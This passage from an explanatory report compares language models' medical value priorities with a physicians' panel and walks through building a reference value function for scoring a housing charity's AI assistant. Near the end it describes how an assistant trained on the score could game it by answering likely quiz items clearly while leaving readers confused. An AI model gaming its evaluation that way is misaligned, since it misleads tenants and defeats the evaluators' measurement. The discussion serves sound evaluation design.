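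The researchers fitted a pooled profile to all 25 physicians' votes, then measured each model's distance from it using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with nothing in common. To see how much distance is normal among physicians, they compared each physician with a pooled profile of the others, and repeated this on 10,000 random resamples of the panel. The median distance was 0.053, and 95% of the distances were below 0.147. They counted models above 0.147 as outliers.

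| Model | Distance | Share for autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.176 | 6.1% |
| Grok 4 | 0.167 | 8.1% |
| Sonar Pro | 0.150 | 12.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.149 | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.128 | 20.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.043 | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.016 | 31.2% |

The first four models fell outside the physicians' range. The other eight, including five not in the table, were inside.

This is a fairer test than distance from an average alone, because a model can pass with a view that only a minority of physicians hold. But the distance combines all four principles and doesn't show which ones a model weights more or less than the physicians do. All 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less than the lowest individual physician's share, 16.7%. Two of those six, GLM 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, still passed the test.

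These models could pass partly because some physicians were far from the pooled profile in the opposite direction. Two of the three most distant physicians gave autonomy a share of about 80%. Their distance helps set the limit, so a model that gives autonomy 11% can fall within it. Comparing the models with the physicians' range on each principle separately would avoid this problem.

### How firm the result is

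Fifty choices are not many for estimating four weights. The researchers could distinguish only 11 of the 25 physicians' profiles from equal weighting. Random error spreads out the physicians' profiles, which widens the range and makes the test easier to pass. An alternative analysis that pulls uncertain profiles towards the group average put eight models outside the range, each with a probability of at least 88%.

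The small panel also makes the pooled profile uncertain. For each of the four original outliers, the 95% interval for its distance extends below the limit of 0.147, so the count of four could be too high or too low. The order of the models is more reliable, since Gemini and Mistral were closest to the physicians in every version of the analysis, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were among the farthest.

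The tags themselves are open to dispute. Eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and agreed with one another only 59% of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a principle at all, rather than whether it promoted or violated it. A majority of them chose a different tag from the original for only 38 of the 400 combinations of option and principle, but changing those 38 tags and refitting the weights gave six of the 12 models a different top priority. So it is much safer to say that a model is far from the physicians than to say which principle it puts first.

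The results also apply only to the model versions tested. The researchers tested the 12 models in January 2026 and repeated the test on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's distance was 0.141, just inside the limit, and its share for autonomy was 12%, about double GPT-5.2's.

The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, who spent about an hour on the survey. The panel can't show whether physicians in other countries would give more weight to a family's wishes or to scarce resources. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes a large international study of clinical decisions. According to Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, the project aims to compare models' decisions with those of communities in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States.

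### Judges fitted to one expert

A pooled profile can also describe the individuals behind it poorly. Two studies tested this by trying to make language models score business ideas as particular experts would. The subject is far from medicine, but the experts were similarly divided.

In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,100 expert scores for 307 product ideas. One AI judge received examples scored by the expert it was supposed to imitate, a second received examples scored by other experts, and a third received only the scoring rubric.

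The personalised judge usually came closest. The researchers took the half of the ideas that each expert rated highest and checked how many the judge also put in its top half:

| What the experts rated | Pooled judge | Personalised judge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 46% | 62% |
| Market size | 49% | 67% |
| Specificity | 59% | 64% |
| User need | 61% | 62% |
| Competitive advantage | 66% | 64% |
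| Innovativeness | 68% | 56% |

Pooling did better on innovativeness, perhaps because experts in at least two of the three fields agreed on it relatively well. If experts share a standard, one expert's scores help predict another's.

One idea was to adapt the screens of an electronic medical records system to each user's role. An expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalised judge also gave it 2, while the pooled judge gave it 4. Both judges described the idea as a plausible extension of known technology, but the pooled judge had learned a more generous standard from the other experts.

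Fitting a model to one person is still difficult. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce nine experts' scores with a small open model. Even after further training on each expert's scores, the model matched them exactly only 22% to 46% of the time. The researchers also tried editing the model using a description of each expert's background, but adding the expert's own account of how they scored ideas made the results worse for seven of the nine. The experts wrote these accounts after scoring, so they may have been justifying their scores rather than describing how they reached them. Physicians' stated priorities could be misleading for the same reason, which is an argument for inferring weights from choices, as VALUEPRISM does.

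The choice of reference also affects how good a medical AI judge appears to be. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. The first standard can be easy to meet, because when experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and several human raters assessed whether medical answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, but only three were more lenient than the raters' consensus. The evidence of leniency was weaker still when the judges were compared with the more lenient clinician. If an evaluator reported only one of these comparisons, the judges could look careless or acceptable depending on which one it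 was.

### Advice when patients state their values

Neither a pooled judge nor a personalised one represents the patient. In 2026 a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School proposed labels that would disclose the values built into medical AI tools (University of Minnesota, *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*). *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) reports an experiment run to provide data for such labels.

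Basu gave four models two cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. Each case appeared once without a stated preference and 12 times with a statement from the patient, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". Each model made a recommendation and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

All four models reported considering the patient's values in every usable response to such a statement. This is weak evidence, because the instructions were to consider those values and the answer form included a question about whether they had. Their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but the paper's own formula gives 13% to 27%.

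The models did not always move in the right direction either. For eight of the statements, Basu had decided in advance whether treatment should become more or less aggressive. DeepSeek-R1 moved the right way on all eight, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on six, and Gemini 3 Pro on five. Gemini was closest to the physicians in VALUEPRISM, so a model that resembles physicians on average may still respond poorly to a particular patient.

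A small shift isn't necessarily a mistake, because the medical evidence may favour one treatment so strongly that a patient's preference should change the advice only slightly. A model that starts at 2 can also go down by only one point. No clinicians judged how far the advice should have moved, and the models rated their own aggressiveness. The experiment is a pilot, with two cases and one answer to each statement.

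Basu also tried six changes to the instructions for GPT-5.2 on the cardiology case. Asking the model to score each treatment against several criteria, or to state its own default values first, raised the number of correct directions from four to five out of eight. Making it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect.

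VALUEPRISM provides some supporting evidence. Chandak and colleagues reversed value-laden phrases in the cases, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment. Three models then departed from their usual recommendation in 23% of trials, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original cases. The models respond to what patients want, but other features of a case often outweigh it.

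### The majority, the spread or the patient

Given these studies, developers have to choose whether a medical model should give the advice that most physicians would give, vary its advice as physicians do, or follow the values of the patient it is advising.

Requiring models to match the majority gives evaluators a clear standard, gives patients predictable advice, and protects patients from one physician's unusual views. If 24 of 25 physicians recommend the same option, there should be a very good reason for a model to recommend the other. But if the panel splits 13 to 12, marking the minority's answer wrong would treat nearly half the physicians as mistaken.

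A model that reproduced the spread of physicians' choices would recommend an option to 60% of patients if 60% of physicians would choose it. This would keep a minority view from disappearing when one model replaces many physicians. It would also prevent a small bias in the model from determining the advice every patient gets.

However, reproducing the split makes each patient's advice partly a matter of chance, so someone who asked twice could get opposite answers. It also does worse on any benchmark that scores agreement with individual physicians. If the split is 60 to 40, a model that reproduces it agrees with a randomly chosen physician 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that always follows the majority.

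A model can tell the patient that physicians are divided and explain why, which preserves the disagreement without choosing at random. The models in VALUEPRISM already do part of this. On average, their answers mentioned 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides of the dilemma equally, although the models discussed the side they chose at greater length. Consulting several models is another option, but then somebody has to decide which ones to include.

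The case for following the patient is that the patient has to live with the result. Two patients with the same cancer can reasonably want different treatments, and neither the majority opinion among physicians nor the spread of their opinions shows what each patient wants. Clinicians can also badly misjudge what life with a condition is like, as the spinal injury study found. Mount Sinai's *A Thoughtful Way to Adopt AI in Health Care* reports Kohane's argument for personal models that account for the needs of patients and those who care for them, and that can flag cases that don't fit a general policy.

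This is the best of the three aims for a competent adult's decision about their own care, but it is less helpful in many of VALUEPRISM's dilemmas. The premature baby has no stated values, and a patient in a psychiatric emergency may be unable to make the decision. When one patient's treatment uses resources that another needs, following the first patient's wishes can harm the second. Physicians' judgments matter more in such cases, and a model also needs some default when a patient hasn't said what they want.

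## How to build a reference value function for scoring AI judgments

Suppose a housing charity runs an AI assistant that answers tenants' questions, such as whether a landlord can keep a deposit. A fuller answer covers more legal exceptions, but some readers will wrongly apply one to themselves. The charity wants a reference value function that sets how much extra risk of misleading readers is acceptable in exchange for a more complete answer.

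The closest thing to a manual for this is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD and the European Commission wrote for people who rank countries. The handbook divides the work into ten steps and tells developers to document each one. It treats weights as value judgements, however sophisticated the method used to set them.

### The target and the permitted uses

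The charity first has to decide what the index should reproduce. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

The charity's target is the choice an experienced housing adviser would make between two answers for a tenant who will act without further help. The charity permits using the score only to compare versions of the assistant over many questions, and forbids using it to approve a single answer or to train the assistant.

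The score has two components. F is the number of key facts in the answer, out of ten that two housing lawyers listed in advance. M is the number of readers out of 100 who come away with a false belief about what to do, according to a short quiz. The formula is

score = F − W × M

where W is the number of key facts it takes to make up for one more misled reader. The quiz can settle how many people an answer misleads. It can't settle W, so the charity needs advisers' judgments for that.

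### Answers that separate the two components

The obvious way to find W is to show advisers pairs of real answers and ask which they would rather give. A standard model of their choices is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a × ΔF − b × ΔM

where p is the probability of choosing the first answer, and ΔF and ΔM are its leads in key facts and misled readers. W is then b/a. The sizes of a and b depend partly on how consistently the advisers choose, but their ratio does not.

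W may be impossible to estimate from choices between real answers. Suppose every extra fact misleads exactly one more reader. Then ΔM always equals ΔF, and the right-hand side becomes (a − b) × ΔF. Weights of a = 0.25 and b = 0.05 predict the same choices as a = 1.0 and b = 0.8, because a − b is 0.2 in both cases. But W is 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, and collecting more choices between such answers would not show which is right.

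Even a partial correlation between the two differences makes the estimated weights less precise. If the correlation is 0.9, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3 times what it would be with no correlation. The charity would need about five times as many choices to get the same precision.

It should therefore have writers produce answers that break the link, including short answers that mislead many people and long ones that mislead few. Pairs in which one answer is better on both components show whether advisers are paying attention but reveal little about the trade-off, so in most pairs one answer should contain more facts and the other should mislead fewer people.

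The OECD handbook calls this approach conjoint analysis, and market researchers have long used it to find out what buyers would give up for a better product. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes using it to set the weights of AI benchmarks. The proposal is theoretical, and one of its steps needs correcting. It measures how much a component matters by adding up the values of its levels, but analysts often scale those values to sum to zero. If low, medium and high completeness have values of −1, 0 and 1, and three levels of safety have values of −3, 0 and 3, both sums are zero although safety matters three times as much. The gap between a component's best and worst levels, which is 2 for completeness and 6 for safety, correctly measures how much it matters.

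The handbook also warns against double counting. If the charity added "exceptions covered" as a third component, the score would partly count the key facts twice. A high correlation between two components doesn't by itself prove double counting, since they can rise together and still matter for different reasons.

### Why more raters can't replace more questions

The charity recruits housing advisers and reports how it found them, how many declined and how long they have done the job. It runs a separate panel of tenants and publishes W for each panel instead of averaging the two.

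An adviser makes several choices about each question, which together give a rough estimate of W. These estimates vary for three reasons. Advisers differ from one another, the right trade-off differs between questions (a false belief about an eviction can cost someone a home), and any one estimate contains random error. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.3 between advisers, 0.2 between questions and 0.6 for the random error. With R advisers, Q questions and N estimates in total, spread evenly, the variance of the average is

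0.3²/R + 0.2²/Q + 0.6²/N

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of W:

| Advisers | Questions | Estimates | Interval for W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | ±0.25 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | ±0.19 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | ±0.13 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | ±0.12 |
| 150 | 100 (20 per adviser) | 3,000 | ±0.07 |

Increasing the number of questions from 10 to 1,000 barely helps if there are only ten advisers, because their average may differ from other advisers' however many questions they answer. With ten questions, even an unlimited number of advisers would leave an interval of ±0.12. Forty advisers answering forty questions do slightly better than 1,000 advisers answering ten, with less than a sixth as many answers to collect.

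*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) describes the same ceiling in psychology, where researchers often recruit many people and show them few items. In one field it mentions, the average study had 80 participants and 12 items. The paper suggests giving different items to different groups. If 30 people answer 15 questions each, splitting them into three groups of ten with different questions raises the number of questions covered from 15 to 45. The last row of the table uses the same idea.

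AI evaluations often have the opposite design, with many items and three to five ratings of each. In simulations from *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), it took at least 25 raters per item to separate two models on one common measure of error, even with 1,000 items. On another measure, adding items helped more than adding raters, so the best split between the two depends on the measure.

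Analysts also need rater identifiers, because a result can look much firmer than it is if they don't know which answers came from the same person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. They simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other, and calculated how easily chance could produce the gap in accuracy between them. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored who had given each rating and 0.045 when they kept each person's ratings together. In a set of online comments rated in batches, allowing for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

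### Repeated choices and a test on new advisers

Each adviser answers alone. If the charity later holds a discussion or Delphi rounds, it keeps the first answers.

Advisers see about a tenth of the pairs twice, with the two answers in swapped positions the second time. If an adviser gives their settled choice with probability q each time, the two choices match with probability q² + (1 − q)². A match rate of 82% therefore implies q = 0.9, so a formula could predict at most 90% of that adviser's choices. By the same calculation, the 71% match rate in the global disability surveys implies that a formula could predict at most about 82% of choices.

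The charity then fits the formula to the choices of 30 advisers about 30 questions and tests it on ten other advisers and ten other questions. This is harder than holding back a random tenth of all choices, but those choices would come from the same advisers and questions used to fit the formula, so the test could not show whether the weights work for anyone else.

Suppose the fitted weights are a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, so W is 0.5. In one test pair, the first answer has nine facts and misleads six readers, while the second has seven facts and misleads one. The formula gives 0.6 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.3, so a predicted 43% of advisers would choose the first answer. The charity checks the formula's calibration by comparing such predictions with the advisers' actual choices across many pairs.

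The value function should also predict the new choices better than simpler rules do. Suppose it predicts 78% of them, while a rule that puts the two components on a common scale and weights them equally predicts 77%. The choices would then be weak evidence for the exact value of W, as with Dawes's equal weights.

### Publishing the doubt about each weight

After the test, the charity refits the formula to all 40 advisers and 40 questions. It publishes every response under an anonymous rater number, along with W = 0.50 and its interval, 0.38 to 0.62. By comparison, only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

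The interval matters because it can change the winner. Here are three versions of the assistant, with their average results:

| Version | Facts | Misled readers | Score at W = 0.38 | At 0.50 | At 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.0 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Careful | 7.5 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Brief | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Brief ranks last at every weight in the interval, so the charity can drop it. Full and Careful swap ranks at W = 0.43, so their order is unresolved. The larger study in the last row of the earlier table would just about settle their order, provided its estimate of W stayed near 0.50.

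This is a simple sensitivity analysis. The OECD handbook recommends varying the other decisions too, such as which components to include, how to put them on a common scale and whether to add or multiply them. Such decisions can matter a lot. In the handbook's example index of countries' technology, enrolment in science degrees has a weight of 0.16 under one method of factor analysis and 0.02 under another. If the ranking stays the same under every reasonable alternative, the charity can stop arguing about the details.

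### Finding the trade-off a model makes

As the comparison with the GRI showed, average scores don't show how a model trades off giving more facts against misleading more readers. The charity can measure this with a perturbation test, in which the model chooses between two answers. The first gives seven facts and misleads two readers, and the second gives nine facts. The charity raises the number of readers the second answer misleads until the model rejects it.

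In the reference value function, two extra facts offset four extra misled readers, so a model that matches it should switch to the other answer at about four. Given the interval for W, the switch could come anywhere from about three to five. A model that switches only at ten has a W of 0.2 and accepts far more risk than the advisers would. The charity repeats the test from other starting points and with the two answers in the opposite order.

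### When to trust an automated grader

The charity can't pay lawyers to count the key facts in every answer, so it wants a language model to do it. A sensible minimum requirement is that the model agrees with experts at least as closely as the experts agree with each other.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of military planning, used a version of this rule. Four experts graded 190 items and agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.43. To qualify as a grader, a language model had to agree with the experts' majority at least that well and also spot failures accurately. Only one of three models passed, with a kappa of 0.54.

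This version is too lenient, because a majority is easier to agree with than an individual. Suppose three experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, but their majority is right 90% of the time. A grader that is right only 73% of the time would agree with that majority 68% of the time, so it would pass.

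In a fairer comparison, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues left out one expert at a time and measured how well the grader and that expert each agreed with the majority of the other three. The grader's average kappa was 0.46 and the left-out expert's was 0.52, so the grader was probably slightly worse than an expert, though 190 items are too few to be sure. Agreement was much lower on the most serious mistakes, at 0.21. The experts' notes suggest this was because "pass" on those items meant the mistake was present.

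*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the fairer comparison into a statistical test. The test leaves out each expert in turn and checks whether the model matches the remaining experts about as well as the omitted expert does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the experts. The test needs at least three experts and 50 to 100 examples.

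That test requires the same people to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by replacing one human rating of each item with the model's and measuring how much disagreement rises. By default, a model passes if the rise is clearly less than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 data sets, models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough.

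A model can pass this test and still disagree with a small group of raters, so the charity should run it separately for groups whose views might differ. Omar and colleagues also recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Matching experts means little if they hardly agree with each other. Passing the test on counting facts is not evidence that a grader can set W.

### Version 2

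Before publishing version 1, the charity writes down what would make it issue a version 2:

- a change in housing law that alters the key facts
- a new panel whose W differs from the old one by more than chance would explain
- a fresh sample in which advisers prefer the higher-scoring answer less than 70% of the time

Without such a list, the charity could find reasons to revise the weights whenever its own assistant scored badly. It can still correct plain mistakes, but it needs to record the corrections publicly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues froze their scoring rules before grading any model and documented the corrections they had made after the experts' trial, including 13 items with reversed wording.

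Suppose version 2 lowers W to 0.40. Full's score rises from 6.3 to 6.8 and Careful's from 6.5 to 6.7, so Full takes the lead even though neither one's answers have changed. The charity therefore rescores all its old results and publishes both sets, which it can do only if it has kept the answers and quiz results. Without the rescored results, someone will compare a new score with an old one and see progress that didn't happen. The same danger arose when the UK changed its value set.

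According to the OECD handbook, constant weights can be justified for following change over time, but weights should change if the aim is to define best practice or set priorities. Rescoring lets the charity change its weights and still follow change over time.

A new grader also requires a new version, because a pass mark set with one grader means little with another. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade nine others on 178 requests from scientists. The graders ranked the models similarly, though they disagreed about first place. But the number of models with an acceptable average score was zero, one or two, depending on the grader.

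### Where the analogy with medicine is weakest

Intensive care researchers could compare their scores with deaths, but no later event will show that W should have been 0.4. This is the most serious objection to borrowing from medicine, but it applies equally to medicine's own value sets. Such an index can still fail a test if its raters contradict themselves, its formula mispredicts new choices, or a new panel produces different weights.

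The charity can also reduce the part that nobody can check. It measures misled readers with a quiz, and it could follow up with tenants to see whether they lost money. It could then show advisers those consequences and check whether their W changes. Separate experts could compare whole answers without seeing the formula, much as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest for their planning test. These checks would not reveal a value that every adviser gets wrong in the same way.

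A more practical worry is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. An assistant trained on the charity's score could learn to answer the likely quiz questions clearly and leave readers confused about everything else. M would fall even though the answers were as misleading as before. Banning the score from training doesn't remove the problem, because a developer who tries 100 versions and keeps the highest-scoring one is also optimising for it. Bean and colleagues point out that methods gradually come to fit any widely used benchmark, even when developers act in good faith.

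Hospitals and doctors also respond to being scored, but training an AI model on a score can exploit flaws in the formula much faster and more thoroughly. However, AI evaluators can give the same model new questions at any time, while a hospital can't treat the same patients again. The charity should keep some questions and quiz items secret, replace them regularly, and ask advisers to compare the highest-scoring answers. If advisers preferred the higher-scoring answer in 78% of pairs before the score became a target and in only 60% afterwards, the score has become a worse measure of what they value.

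AI may also change how the raters judge. Advisers who read AI answers every day may come to expect long, fluent answers and worry less about the readers those answers confuse. A reference fitted to these advisers' judgments would partly reward new assistants for resembling old ones.

Medical raters were subject to such influence too. The clinicians behind the GRI had learned to read glucose records from standard reports, and patients' views of an illness change as they live with it. Influence can also help, since an adviser who has seen many AI mistakes may judge the risk better than before. The charity can record how much each adviser uses AI and compare the W of heavy and light users. It can also keep today's answer pairs and show them to a new panel in five years. If W has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3 by then, the charity will know that advisers tolerate more misleading answers, but it will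 have to ask them why.
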